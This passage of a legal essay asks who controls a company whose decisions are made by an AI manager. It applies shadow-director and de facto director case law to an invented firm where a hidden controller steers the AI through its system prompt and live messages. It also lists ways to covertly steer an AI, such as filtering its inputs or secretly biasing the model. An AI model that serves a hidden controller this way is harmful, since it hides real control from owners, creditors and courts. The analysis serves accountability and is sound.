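# Who really controls an AI nominally placed in charge of a firm

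## Formal authority, real control and the ways to steer an AI manager

An AI manager is an AI system that, according to the company using it, makes the company's business decisions. Since 2014, a handful of firms have announced AI systems in senior posts, with titles ranging from board adviser to chief executive. Outsiders cannot tell from a title whether a person is telling the system what to decide. A hidden controller is someone who steers a company's decisions without being named anywhere. Hidden controllers have long run companies through relatives, employees, paid stand-ins and other companies. Courts, company registrars and auditors have responded with attribution tests, which are rules for deciding whose act, decision or control something counts as. These tests were developed for human go-betweens, and it is unclear how many of them still work when the go-between is software.

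### Companies, boards and directors

A company is a legal person, separate from its investors, and can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Möslein's *Robots in the Boardroom* lists five features that companies share across the world: separate legal personality, limited liability (creditors can claim the company's assets but not the shareholders' own), shares that owners can sell, ownership by investors, and management by a board. Shareholders elect the board, which consists of one or more directors and has authority over all but the most fundamental decisions.

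The *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares* are the default constitution for an English private company and apply unless it adopts its own. Under article 3, the directors manage the business and may use all the company's powers. Shareholders keep a reserve power to order the directors, by special resolution, to do or not do a particular thing. They can also dismiss a director by an ordinary majority vote under section 168 of the UK *Companies Act 2006*. Someone validly appointed to the board is an appointed director.

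The names on the record let a supplier check who may sign for the company and a court see who owes it duties. Since November 2025, individuals in the UK have had to verify their identity before acting as directors. Under section 161, a person's acts as a director stay valid even if their appointment is later found to be defective, which protects outsiders who relied on it.

The Act also applies to people based on what they do, because otherwise anyone could run a company and leave the legal risk with somebody else. Under section 250, "director" includes "any person occupying the position of director, by whatever name called", which covers a de facto director, who acts as a director without a valid appointment. Section 251 adds the shadow director, a person whose directions or instructions the company's directors are accustomed to follow. The register shows who holds the office, but establishing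 who makes the decisions requires looking into the facts.

### Where the law leaves an AI manager

Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires every UK company to have at least one human director (a "natural person"). If a company has none, the government can order it to appoint one within one to three months, and ignoring the order is an offence. According to the Act's official notes, the other directors can be any legal person, including another company, but an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot fill those positions either. Parliament has also passed a stricter rule, section 156A, which requires all directors to be human, with some exceptions, but by August 2026 ministers had brought it into force only for specified purposes.

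Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, already has the stricter rule. Section 141(b) of its *General Corporation Law* requires each board member to be "a natural person", although a draft Delaware law would exempt companies managed by AI systems. Section 142, which covers officers such as chief executives, does not include that requirement. The board has wide freedom to set officers' titles and duties, but the business must still be run "by or under the direction of" the board, unless the company's certificate of incorporation gives the board's powers to some other person.

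Daeenabi, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that many of the reasons for requiring human directors are historical and that US companies should have the option of AI directors. The obvious difficulty is accountability, because someone has to owe the duties and answer lawsuits. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, considered whether AI systems should have their own legal personality in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the commission thought it unclear that any present system was advanced enough. It also compared AI systems with corporations and considered a form of AI personality with "underlying owners or people with control". Even under that reform, there might still be a human behind the AI to identify.

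For now, an AI system's "appointment" is usually a title or a delegation of work. The best-known case is Vital, an algorithm that the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures put on its board in 2014. As Möslein points out, Vital never became a director under Hong Kong law, and the firm's human directors treated it as an observer, although the press reported that it would vote on investments like the human members. Chief Justice Andrew Bell's *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collects later examples, including a "rotating CEO" at a subsidiary of the Chinese company NetDragon and an adviser to the board of an Australian estate agents' institute. Bell suggests that such announcements are "perhaps hyperbolic or attention seeking".

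Delegating work to an AI is the more serious possibility, but its legal basis is shaky. The UK Act does not expressly allow directors to delegate, as a University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2020) blog post observed, so the power has to come from the company's constitution. Article 5 of the model articles lets directors delegate any of their powers to "such person or committee" as they think fit, and take the powers back later. An AI system is neither a person nor a committee. Bell makes the same point about the Australian statute, whose list of permitted delegates ends with "any other person", and concludes that directors there have no power to delegate to AI. The Oxford post read the Australian provision more broadly, as allowing many kinds of delegation. Bell's reading seems to fit the wording better in both countries.

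If he is right, a board that "delegates" to an AI system is using a tool, and the resulting decision is still legally the board's. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) gives a matching account of existing law, in which only human officials or collective bodies such as the board can act as the company itself, though someone can use a computer program as an instrument for acting. The difficulty is identifying who is acting through the program.

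### Harrow Freight, an invented example

Harrow Freight Ltd does not exist. It is an invented English company, and the facts are these.

- Harrow rents its AI manager from a developer.
- Mr Cole is the only appointed director. He signs what the AI produces.
- Ms Rao holds no shares and no office. She wrote the AI's standing instructions, the text that an AI system receives in advance and that shapes all its later decisions (engineers call it a system prompt). She also keeps the password that changes them.
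- In one year the AI took 200 large decisions. Ms Rao sent it messages about 40 of them, and the AI followed 38.
- Ms Rao's consultancy receives 60% of Harrow's profit.

On paper, Harrow is in order. It has one human director, Mr Cole, and he would pass an identity check. Because he is the sole director, the model articles let him make decisions without a board meeting, so there is no other director to ask him why he signed.

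He may well be in breach of his own duties. Section 173 requires a director to exercise independent judgment, and section 174 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. Mondaq's *Deploying AI To Assist Board Decision-Making* (2026), a legal note for English boards, warns that a director who simply follows an AI model's output risks breaching the duty of independent judgment, and that a director who delegates a task must still supervise it. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) notes that company law has never required directors to do every task behind a decision themselves, but that judges defer to business decisions on the assumption that the directors are their main authors. Montagnani and Passador would keep that deference where AI informs human judgment and withdraw it where AI replaces it. Mr Cole seems to have let AI replace his judgment.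 A ruling against him, however, would establish only that he neglected his job, not who was doing it in his place.

### Seven ways to steer an AI manager

Harrow's AI manager, like most current ones, would be a language model (a program trained to produce text) running inside ordinary software. When a decision is due, the software gathers the standing instructions, the relevant documents and any messages, and passes them to the model as one long text. The model writes a reply, which may include a request to use a tool, such as sending an email or making a payment. The software then carries out the request, blocks it or holds it for a human. A person can intervene at each of these points, and at two more outside the individual decision. The examples below, set at Harrow, are hypothetical.

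1. Live messages. While the AI is weighing a warehouse lease, Ms Rao writes to it and tells it to turn the lease down.
2. Standing instructions. Ms Rao writes once that Harrow should buy fuel from suppliers on a certain list. Every later fuel purchase follows the list, and she never has to mention fuel again.
3. Training or choice of model. The developer trains a new version on examples that reward fast growth, and the AI begins to favour borrowing. A customer with several models to choose from can get a similar result by picking the boldest.
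4. Control of what information it sees. Whoever collects the hauliers' quotes leaves out the cheapest. The AI picks the best of the rest, and its reasoning is perfectly sound on the quotes it had.
5. Limits on its tools and money. The company's bank lets the AI spend up to £20,000 at a time. It can lease lorries but cannot buy them, whatever it would have preferred.
6. Approval or veto. Mr Cole declines to sign a contract, and the contract does not happen.
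7. The power to replace it. Mr Cole ends the rental and hires a different system, or the developer withdraws the model.

A human manager who fears dismissal may start guessing what the boss wants, but an AI system has no comparable reason to guess unless its training or instructions give it one. A person can still steer the company through replacement, without giving an order, by trying out five systems and keeping the one whose decisions suit them.

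The channels also leave different evidence. A live message is dated and attached to one decision, so an investigator with the logs can find it quickly. Standing instructions leave a text and, if someone kept the old versions, a history of changes. A missing quote leaves no trace in the AI's own records, because they cover only what the AI received. Training leaves traces with the developer, who may be in another country. An investigator who reads only the message log will therefore tend to find hidden controllers who are careless or in a hurry, and miss those who carefully set up their control at the start.

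One person will not necessarily hold all seven ways to steer the AI. At Harrow, the developer controls the training, Ms Rao the standing instructions and Mr Cole the signature. Petrin argues that people can usually trace harm from AI to a failure in something like design, training, selection, deployment or supervision, and that harm with nobody behind it is likely to be rare. This suggests that someone will usually be responsible, but it doesn't settle who. Bell leaves open whether the AI provider, the company using the system or both should answer for what it does, and whether it matters that the user can configure a closed system and choose the data in it.

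### Who caused it, who could change it, who profits

Arguments about control often run together three questions that can have three different answers.

The question of who caused a decision is about the past, and about one decision at a time. A person caused a decision, in the sense that matters here, if it would have come out differently without them. The figure of 38 out of 40 measures only how often the AI's decisions agreed with Ms Rao. The AI might have reached some of those 38 decisions anyway, particularly since it was already working from instructions that she wrote. One way to check is to give the same model the same material without her message, several times because the replies vary, and see whether the outcome changes. Nobody can do that with a human director. With an AI, it requires the developer's help and the exact version of the model that Harrow was using at the time.

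Counting messages can also understate her influence. Her messages account for at most 38 of the 200 decisions, or 19%, but her standing instructions also applied to the 160 on which she sent no message. Those instructions may have settled a great deal if they included a list of favoured customers, but very little if they amounted to "be prudent". Even the two messages that the AI did not follow are weak evidence of its independence, because one of her standing instructions may have outranked them.

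Someone can have the power to change Harrow's decisions for years without using it. Ms Rao can rewrite the standing instructions tonight. Mr Cole can refuse to sign, but that stops only one decision, and the next will follow the same instructions. As the sole director, he has the company's powers and could presumably demand the password, but he might not get it, and the difference between having the right to demand it and being able to obtain it matters a good deal. The developer could alter every decision Harrow makes by altering the model, but if it has never changed anything with Harrow in mind, it would be odd to conclude that the developer runs a freight company.

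Money is often the easiest of the three to trace. Ms Rao's 60% share of the profit gives her a motive, which is a good reason to look hard at her. But a lender on a profit-sharing deal could receive the same 60% without ever sending the AI a message, and someone steering Harrow as a favour to a customer might take nothing from the company.

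## The Deverell and Buzzle cases: people whose instructions a board follows

Ms Rao is not named on Harrow's record, so a claim against her has to rest on what she does. The obvious rule to try is the one on shadow directors, outsiders whose instructions a board habitually follows. In *Duties owed by shadow directors*, Witney (2016) traces the present definition to an Act of 1917. Much of the litigation concerns how obedient the directors have to be, and all of it rests on the assumption that the directors and the people instructing them can talk to each other.

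### The definition and its exceptions

Under section 251 of the *Companies Act 2006*, someone is a shadow director if the company's directors are "accustomed to act" on his or her directions or instructions. Witney thinks this test is quite hard to satisfy. Directors who follow someone's instructions only occasionally are not "accustomed" to doing so, and a person who controls one director on a larger board cannot determine what the company does.

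The section also protects some people whose word a board regularly follows. Part 10 of the Act, *A company's directors*, lists them, in wording that Parliament revised in 2015:

- people who give advice in a professional capacity, as a solicitor or accountant would;
- people who give instructions, guidance or advice under a function that legislation confers on them, as a regulator would;
- government ministers who give guidance or advice as ministers.

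The protection applies only if following that advice or instruction is the sole reason for calling the person a shadow director. An accountant who also decides which bills the company pays could lose the protection. Parent companies have a narrower exemption, since their subsidiaries' directors usually follow their instructions. That alone does not make the parent a shadow director for the purposes of directors' general duties and two sets of rules on transactions, but it can for other purposes.

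Whether someone is a shadow director matters most once a company has failed. According to *Lurking in the shadows* (2020), a guide by the law firm Kingsley Napley, shadow directors can face disqualification, criminal liability and claims for wrongful trading, which roughly means carrying on business when insolvency has become unavoidable. A liquidator who finds that the appointed director has no money therefore has a good reason to look for a shadow director.

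### From puppet masters to real influence

The early cases made it hard to prove that someone was a shadow director. In Re Hydrodam (1994), Mr Justice Millett required a claimant to prove who the company's directors were, that the defendant directed them how to act, that they did as directed, and that they were accustomed to doing so. He also wanted a pattern in which the board "did not exercise any discretion or judgement of its own", as Vistra's *The Deverell case* quotes him. Another judge that year called the shadow director a puppet master and the directors his cat's paw. On that view, a board had little reason to worry if it read and debated an outsider's proposal before agreeing to it. Vistra, which provides directors and trustees to private clients, recalls that tax advisers generally thought so too.

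The Court of Appeal changed this in Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell (2001), a director disqualification case. The government argued that two men, John Deverell and Peter Hopkins, had been shadow directors. The trial judge had looked for a board that did what it was told and exercised "no substantial independent judgement". The Court of Appeal overruled him, and *Shadow directors a wider definition*, a note by the law firm CMS, calls the court's reading of the definition considerably wider. Lord Justice Morritt set out that reading in five propositions, which Mr Justice Morgan (2018) quoted in full in *Instant Access Properties Ltd v Rosser & others*.

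Morritt reasoned that the legislation is meant to protect the public, so a court should give the definition its normal meaning and not narrow it because disqualification resembles a punishment. His second proposition was that Parliament meant to identify people, other than professional advisers, "with real influence in the corporate affairs of the company". That influence need not cover everything the company does. The phrase "real influence" had appeared in *Re Kaytech International plc* (1999), where Lord Justice Robert Walker said that the influence may be concealed, open or a mixture of the two.

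The third proposition, the most useful one for an investigator who has an AI system's logs, is that the court decides objectively whether a message was a direction. Nobody has to prove that the sender expected obedience or that the receiver felt bound, and a message can be a direction even if both of them called it a suggestion. Morritt said that in most cases it will be enough to prove "the communication and its consequence". The fourth proposition is that advice can count as a direction. Parliament specifically exempted professional advice, which implies that other advice is covered, and Morritt thought that advice, direction and instruction all had "guidance" in common.

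Morritt's fifth proposition rejected the trial judge's test, which required the board to surrender its discretion to the outsider. A board that does so certainly has a shadow director, but the Act requires only that the board be accustomed to act on the outsider's instructions, and Morritt would not add to that requirement. He disliked describing the board as a puppet for the same reason. *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another*, a digest of the judgment, adds that the directors can consider the instructions before complying, and that if they usually took the person's advice, it is irrelevant that they used their own discretion when he gave none.

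Vistra concludes that someone whose proposals a board regularly approves may now be its shadow director, even if the board considers each proposal independently. Influence over trivial matters probably isn't enough. CMS reads the judgment as requiring directions on matters essential to the company's governance, including its finances. A single area can be enough if it is important. In *Re Mea Corporation Ltd*, as summarised by Maitland Chambers, the court held that two men were directors or shadow directors because they controlled how three companies used their trading income and paid their trade creditors.

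### When the habit begins

Deverell made obedience easier to prove, but the directors still have to be "accustomed" to it. A board might begin following an outsider's instructions in January and plainly have made a practice of it by June. In Ultraframe v Fielding (2005), Mr Justice Lewison held that such a finding does not retroactively invalidate transactions from before the practice existed. No set number of instructions makes a practice. Morgan, reviewing the cases up to 2018, found no clear legal test and said the answer depended on what the person actually did.

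Lewison also held that controlling "a governing majority of the board" is enough. Otherwise, a controller could escape the rule by adding a director who did nothing and so never followed instructions. In 2014 the UK government considered also covering people who instruct only one of several directors. Witney reports that the government dropped the idea, which even its proposers had thought might interfere with joint ventures and private equity deals. Instead, it let courts disqualify a person who had instructed a director in the conduct that got that director disqualified.

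*Instant Access* shows that a board can follow outsiders' instructions without giving them everything they want. The company earned commission when its members bought properties from developers. Two men, Mr Moore and Mr Rosser, gave instructions from outside the board. One director, Mrs Gifford, was an accountant with no real business experience, who held the post because it did not suit either man to hold it. The other director was a company acting as the men's nominee. A meeting in 2003 discussed how much of the commission should go to a second company in which the men had interests. Everyone present knew that Mr Moore wanted 90%, but they settled on 50% because they thought they could defend that figure to the tax authorities.

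Although Mrs Gifford did not always do what the two men wanted, Morgan found that she was accustomed to act on their instructions, and that both men were shadow directors for at least some of the company's activities. He then considered separately whether the directors had been following instructions when they took the decisions under challenge.

The duties a shadow director owes the company are less settled. Lewison thought that being a shadow director did not by itself create a duty of loyalty. Mr Justice Newey disagreed in Vivendi v Richards (2013) and held that shadow directors owe duties at least in relation to the instructions they give. Since 2015, the Act has applied directors' general duties to shadow directors so far as those duties are capable of applying. Witney argues that this left the law far from clear and might make lenders and large shareholders nervous about ordinary dealings.

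### Buzzle, where pressure was not enough

The leading case on that worry is Australian. In 2000, six resellers of Apple products merged to form Buzzle Operations. William Fry's *Shadow Directors* (2012) records that Apple advised on the structure of the merger and on financial systems, supplied stock on credit, and took a charge over Buzzle's assets as security. Buzzle was insolvent by November 2000 but kept trading. Apple appointed receivers in March 2001, according to Lavan's *The dangers of lurking in the shadows*. Buzzle's liquidators later sued Apple and its finance director, James Likidis, arguing that they had been shadow directors and were liable for the insolvent trading.

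Bright Law's *Could a lender become a shadow director of a debtor?* quotes the Australian definition, which covers a person's "instructions or wishes" and so looks wider than the British one. Despite this helpful wording, the liquidators lost before Justice White in 2010 and on appeal in 2011. Mondaq's *Not buzzing at shadows* gives the main reason. If directors decide that doing what an outsider wants is in the company's best interests, the decision is theirs, even if the outsider has threatened to enforce its security.

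Bright Law's *Buzzle shadow director appeal dismissed* lists the appeal court's propositions on shadow directors. A bank or other outsider with a genuine interest of its own does not become a shadow director merely because the board tends to take its advice for fear of angering it. The "vital factor" is the potential to control the company, and it matters little that the person leaves some areas alone or that the board sometimes disregards them. However, a claimant has to show "something more" than a position of control, namely that the person used that power.

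English judges have treated lenders similarly. In Ultraframe, Lewison accepted that a lender may watch its money closely and impose conditions, even when the directors feel they have little practical choice. He thought the same of a customer with enough buying power to dictate terms to its suppliers. According to the law firm Walker Morris, the court in Smithton v Naggar also held that a creditor may protect its own interests without necessarily becoming a shadow director.

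Buzzle is in some tension with Deverell, where Morritt held that directors can consider an instruction carefully and still be following it. In Buzzle, the directors' careful consideration made the decision their own. The difference may perhaps lie in why the board complied. If a supplier threatens to stop deliveries, the directors face a new commercial problem, and paying may be the best solution. They would pay the same supplier on a shadow director's instruction mainly because he told them to. Neither court put the distinction in quite these terms, and a lender who sends daily instructions about which bills to pay could fall on either side of it.

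### Counting Ms Rao's instructions

Under the first of Millett's four requirements, a liquidator of Harrow would have to name the company's directors, and Mr Cole is the only one. The AI manager is not a director, so the fact that it regularly follows Ms Rao's messages does not meet the definition by itself. The liquidator would have to show that Mr Cole was accustomed to act on her instructions. He signs what the AI produces, including its decisions on the matters she wrote to it about, and as sole director he is a governing majority on his own.

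Ms Rao's lawyers would point out that she sent messages about only 40 of the 200 large decisions. The liquidator would reply that her standing instructions applied to all 200. The cases don't really support her lawyers' way of counting. If a board usually follows someone's advice when it gets it, the occasions on which the person gave none are irrelevant. Leaving out the 160 decisions she sent no message about, the AI followed her in 38 out of 40, or 95%. The two messages it did not follow are no more of an obstacle than Mrs Gifford's occasional refusals. The subject of the 40 decisions matters more. She had real influence in Morritt's sense if they concerned borrowing, leases and which suppliers to pay, but probably not if they concerned the colour of the lorries.

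The live messages may therefore be enough to make her a shadow director. The standing instructions matter when the court then asks which decisions she has to answer for. Morgan looked at the particular decision under challenge, and Newey tied a shadow director's duties to the instructions they gave. Suppose that 30 of the 160 silent decisions were fuel contracts, and that the AI chose the supplier each time from Ms Rao's list. Adding those to the 38 gives 68 decisions that followed her specific directions. A vague instruction such as "be prudent" would add little to that count. The cases support counting standing instructions, but only for the decisions they shaped, which will usually give a figure between 40 and 200.

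A harder case would be a controller who writes the standing instructions once and never sends a live message. She still seems to fall within the definition in section 251, because the word "accustomed" describes the directors' conduct and nothing in the definition requires a fresh instruction each time. A board that follows one instruction on 200 occasions seems to fit the words at least as well as a board that follows 200 instructions once each. It also does more than the single act of obedience that Witney says is not enough. No decided case confirms this reading, probably because people who control human directors generally have to keep talking to them.

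Timing is also a problem. A human board takes a while to fall into a habit, and Lewison's rule protects what it did before then. An AI manager applies its standing instructions from the first decision, and could take 50 decisions on its first morning. Mr Cole's habit of signing would take longer to form, even if only by a few days. The earliest contracts might therefore fall outside the period in which Ms Rao was a shadow director, although the same sentence in the instructions determined both them and the later ones.

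She has two other defences. She owns a consultancy, so she could say that she gave advice in a professional capacity. That poorly describes her role, because she wrote the text that the AI works from and kept the only password to it. A client can decline an adviser's advice, but Mr Cole could not even edit the text. She could also compare herself with Apple, since 60% of Harrow's profit goes to her consultancy and she has an interest of her own to protect. But Buzzle's directors knew what Apple wanted and decided whether to go along with it, and nothing suggests that Mr Cole ever made such a decision about what she wanted.

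### Instructions that reach Mr Cole through the AI

The weakest part of the case against Ms Rao is that she never tells Mr Cole anything. Millett required proof that the defendant had directed the directors, but Ms Rao instructs a piece of software, and Mr Cole sees only the contract it produces.

Using a human go-between would not protect her, because the instructions would still be hers. In *Instant Access*, Mr Moore was often away, and the man behind the nominee director testified that anything Mr Moore wanted would have come through Mr Rosser or possibly Mrs Gifford. Morgan still accepted that the nominee acted on Mr Moore's instructions.

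But an intermediary can do more than pass on messages. Vistra suggests that a wealthy client who wants to avoid being a shadow director could put the company's shares into a trust. The client tells the trustees what he would like, and they decide independently whether to agree before telling the company's directors what they have decided. Vistra argues that if anyone is then a shadow director, it is the trustees. Vistra sells services of this kind, and a court might be less persuaded if the trustees agreed every time. Still, Ms Rao would have to make a similar case, by proving that the AI reached its own conclusions and that her messages were only one of the things it considered.

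That would be difficult on the facts, because the AI followed 38 of her 40 messages and was working from instructions she had written. There is also a legal objection. If responsibility moves to trustees, a claimant can still sue them, because they are people who owe duties. The AI is not a person, and if responsibility stopped there, anyone could avoid section 251 by typing their orders into a program instead of emailing them to the director. Morritt insisted on reading the definition in light of its purpose, so a court would probably treat the AI as a channel for her instructions.

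Mr Cole's knowledge could still make a difference. The High Court decided the most similar recent case on 28 August 2026, reported in Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On And On Consultants*. The registered director of a property company gave evidence that he did little beyond managing construction and signing whatever he received. Another man ran the finances and decided which creditors to pay. Mr Justice Fancourt found that this man was a de facto director, and also a shadow director because the registered director was accustomed to act on his instructions. The court had barred the defendants from contesting the claim after serious failures to disclose documents, so only the judge tested the evidence. Even so, the registered director knew whose instructions he was following.

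If Mr Cole knows that Ms Rao writes the AI's instructions, and signs anyway, his position is much the same. If he has never heard of her, a court would have to decide whether a director can be accustomed to follow the instructions of someone he doesn't know exists. Morritt's third proposition helps the liquidator a little, because it does not require any understanding by "either giver or receiver". But he was discussing how to classify a message that the directors had received. Applying his words to a message they never saw would extend the law, and a claimant might do better to argue that Ms Rao was a de facto director.

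### The developer's position

The company that built Harrow's AI manager has a different kind of influence. Its policies and training affect every copy of the model, so they bear on all 200 of Harrow's decisions and on those of every other customer. It could in principle be a shadow director, because a company can be one under Australian law, as Mondaq's *Spotlight on the Shadows* notes. On the reasoning in Buzzle, though, an ordinary developer should not count as one. It supplies a product on standard conditions, for its own commercial and legal reasons, and the customer decides whether to accept them. A rule that the model must not help anyone evade sanctions restricts what Harrow can do, much as a lender's conditions would, but leaves Mr Cole to decide how to run the freight business. The developer has the potential to control its customers, but the "something more" would be evidence that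 it had used that power over Harrow in particular.

The Buzzle reasoning protects an outsider only when the directors know what the outsider wants and judge that complying is good for the company. Suppose the developer quietly instructs every copy of its model to prefer a payment firm the developer owns. Harrow's board never learns of that preference and so never weighs it, which means the developer cannot say that the board made the decision. The claimant would still have to show that an instruction to thousands of companies at once is a direction to the directors of any one of them. If the developer produced the same preference through training, the claimant might have no instruction to cite.

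A developer that offers to manage the business would be more exposed to liability than one that only supplies a model. Ho v Akai, in the Federal Court of Australia, concerned an electronics group that had handed management authority to another group by agreement in 1999. An Australian subsidiary collapsed the following year, and the claimants alleged that the managing group's parent company and its chief executive had been shadow directors of the subsidiary. The court found enough evidence for a prima facie case, which is well short of finding them liable. An AI developer whose staff wrote Harrow's standing instructions, watched its results and revised the instructions each month would look more like the managing group than like Apple.

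Regulators face less risk. If a regulator used its statutory powers to make AI managers keep a minimum cash reserve, section 251 would exempt it, even if every company obeyed. The exemption covers the regulator's instruction, but would not obviously extend to a developer that also added its own preferences.

### Whether the AI could be the shadow director

Mr Cole signed all 200 decisions, following the AI more faithfully than it follows Ms Rao. Justice Finn, an Australian judge, described the test as finding "the focus of effective decision-making", which at Harrow is most naturally the AI manager. If the AI were human, a liquidator would probably start with it.

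Chief Justice Bell concludes that an AI system cannot be a shadow director under Australian law, because only a person can be one. A company qualifies because Australian legislation treats companies as persons, but no legislation does the same for AI systems. The British definition also begins with "a person", so the result in England should be the same.

Bell is less comfortable with the policy. He asks why an AI system with real influence over a company should escape the standards that apply to directors, if the purpose of the rule is to identify those with such influence. But nobody could enforce those standards against the AI. It has no money to pay damages, and disqualifying it would achieve no more than Mr Cole could by cancelling the rental. A claimant would have to sue a company instead, and Bell warns of complex jurisdictional questions if that company is an AI provider abroad.

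The present rule keeps the focus on humans, since a defendant cannot escape liability by naming the AI as the real shadow director. But it leaves a gap where the AI's decisions do not follow anyone's instructions. If Ms Rao had written only "run the company well" and never sent a message, Mr Cole would still have signed 200 decisions without exercising any judgment, but Harrow would have no shadow director. A liquidator would then have a claim only against Mr Cole.

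## The Holland case: a human acting through a director that is not human

A liquidator who could not prove that Mr Cole followed Ms Rao's instructions might argue instead that she was a de facto director, someone who does a director's job without being appointed. That claim does not depend on what Mr Cole knew about her. But Ms Rao acted through something that is not human, and in the leading case on doing so, *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010), the UK Supreme Court ruled in favour of a man who ran 42 companies through another company that was their only director.

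### How 42 companies came to pay unlawful dividends

From 1999, Michael Holland and his wife Linda used the 42 companies to handle pay and tax for contractors, mostly in information technology. Each contractor became an employee of one company and received a non-voting share in it, so that the company could pay them partly in salary and partly in dividends. The Hollands needed so many companies because a company with annual profits below £300,000 paid corporation tax at 19% to 21%, while a larger one paid 30% to 33%. The only director of all 42 was a company called Paycheck Directors. The Hollands were its directors, but only Mr Holland took an active part.

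The scheme was flawed because Mr Holland had created the trusts that held the voting shares. Tax law therefore treated him as controlling all 42 companies, which had to share a single £300,000 limit. They owed tax at the higher rate, but they had set aside only enough for the lower rate and paid out the rest as dividends. A company may pay dividends only out of available profits, and after the extra tax these companies had none. Mr Holland kept the dividends going until October 2004, although a senior barrister had told him on 18 August that the companies would ultimately lose a fight with the tax authority, HMRC. The companies then went into administration, owing HMRC, their only creditor, about £3.5 million more than they could pay.

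For every payment, someone entered the figures from a contractor's timesheet, and an accounting program then worked out the dividend and printed the purported minutes of a board meeting, with a copy of Mr Holland's signature. The companies had no other authority for paying the money. All five judges nevertheless accepted that Mr Holland had decided on the dividends. Lord Clarke said that each payment merely implemented a scheme Mr Holland had already devised.

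That helps a claimant against Ms Rao, because it suggests that someone who sets a rule in advance can be responsible for what a program does with it. The comparison is limited because Mr Holland's program only did arithmetic. Harrow's AI would do much the same if it bought fuel from the suppliers on Ms Rao's list, but a good deal more if it decided whether to open a depot in Leeds.

### Why Mr Holland won

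HMRC sued under section 212 of the Insolvency Act 1986, which provides a quick way to recover money from a failed company's officers. The section covers de facto directors but not shadow directors, so HMRC had to prove that Mr Holland was a de facto director of the 42 companies. The trial judge found that he was and held him liable for the last few weeks of dividends, but limited the sum to the unpaid tax for that period, about £144,000. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court ruled for Mr Holland by three to two.

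Lord Hope, in the majority, started from the fact that Mr Holland and Paycheck Directors were separate legal persons. HMRC had not alleged that Paycheck Directors was a façade. HMRC's barrister could not name anything Mr Holland had done outside his role as a director of Paycheck Directors, and could say only that Mr Holland did everything. Lord Hope held that if a person acts entirely within his duties as a director of the corporate director, the law must attribute his acts to that role. He refused to ask whether Mr Holland was the "guiding spirit" of the 42 companies or had real influence over them, because people who run corporate directors need to know what they may safely do.

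Lord Collins added that for almost 150 years, a de facto director had been someone whose appointment was defective or had ended. Judges extended the term in the late 1980s to people who had never been appointed, and he thought any further extension was a matter for Parliament. He said that if controlling a sole corporate director were enough to make someone a de facto director, every company with a sole corporate director would also have a de facto director.

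The dissenting judges thought this put form above fact. Lord Walker called the majority's reasoning "the most arid formalism" and feared that it would help cautious people shield themselves from their companies' creditors. In his view, Mr Holland had acted in two capacities at once, as the appointed director of Paycheck Directors and as a de facto director of the companies below it. Lord Walker also answered the worry about every corporate director by distinguishing a person who casts one vote on a board of eight, and so joins in a collective decision, from Mr Holland, who had made the decisions alone.

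Lord Clarke relied partly on a fraud case in which the House of Lords had held a director personally liable for lies he told on his company's behalf. He reasoned that if acting for a company is no defence to fraud, it should not settle whether someone is a de facto director. Lord Collins answered that anyone who lies can be liable for deceit, but HMRC first had to show that Mr Holland owed the 42 companies a director's duties.

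Lord Clarke's other example is closer to Harrow. In it, Mrs Holland is the only director of Paycheck Directors and pays the dividends on her husband's instructions without thinking about them. Lord Clarke said that Mr Holland would then "surely" have been a de facto director of the 42 companies. The majority did not discuss the example. If Lord Clarke was right, Mr Holland was not a de facto director because he held an office in the company he acted through, and Ms Rao holds no such office.

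### The test after Smithton v Naggar

The Court of Appeal restated the test four years later in Smithton v Naggar. According to vLex's *Appeal Court Guidance On De Facto Directors*, Mr Naggar chaired a company that held just over half the votes in another, Hobart, and was connected to several of Hobart's major clients. Neither the joint venture agreement nor Hobart's applications to regulators named him as a director. The trial judge found that he was neither a de facto nor a shadow director, and the appeal court saw no basis for overturning that finding, as Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2014) reported.

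Lady Justice Arden wrote that no single test is definitive. A court asks whether the person was part of the company's system of governance, and whether they took on the status and functions of a director so as to become responsible as one. She gave these practical points:

- The person need not have had a defective appointment.
- The court may have to decide in what capacity the person acted, as it did in Holland.
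- It will usually have to work out how the company is governed, in order to tell which acts are a director's.
- It looks at what the person did and ignores their job title.
- A sincere belief that one was not acting as a director is no defence.
- The court considers all the person's acts together and in context, though in an exceptional case a single act may be enough.
- It matters whether the company treated the person as a director and presented them as one, and whether outsiders thought they were one.
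- Being consulted about directors' decisions, or approving them, does not usually make someone a director, because that person is not making the decision.
- Acts outside the period in dispute can shed light on what the person was doing within it.

She also noted that a de facto director's role may cover only part of the business, and that the same person can be a shadow director as well.

Whether someone is a de facto director depends largely on whether a real board supervised them. Ashfords' *What makes a director* describes a 2021 case about Camila Batmanghelidjh, chief executive of the charity Kids Company. She controlled a large budget, could take out loans for the charity, and once signed a deed beside the printed word "director". The judge found that she was not a de facto director, because the trustees supervised her and kept the highest decisions for themselves. By contrast, Solicitors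 Journal reports that the company in this year's Cavendish judgment had held no board meetings and documented no decisions. The man who ran its finances also instructed its solicitors, dealt with employment contracts and eventually directed it into liquidation.

Judges have sometimes found it more useful to ask whether the person was a "nerve centre" from which the company's activities radiated. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2022) gives two examples of this. The approach would suit Harrow, where Mr Cole signs, nobody supervises Ms Rao, and there is hardly any governance structure to examine.

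Ms Rao could rely on Re Richborough Furniture (1996), which Lord Hope discussed in Holland. In that case, a consultant who provided computer and management services had negotiated with a company's creditors and done part of a finance director's job. The judge held that he was not a de facto director, and that people should have the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether they were acting as a director or as a consultant. Ms Rao also runs a consultancy, Harrow has never presented her as a director, and its suppliers have presumably never heard of her.

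The answer may depend on who decided the content of the standing instructions. If Mr Cole set Harrow's policy on borrowing and suppliers, and Ms Rao turned it into text that the AI could follow, she was doing a technician's job. If she chose the policy herself, she was doing a job that the model articles give to the directors. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a liquidator would need emails, drafts or Mr Cole's evidence to tell them apart. She alone had the password, which suggests that she chose the policy.

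### Parliament and corporate directors

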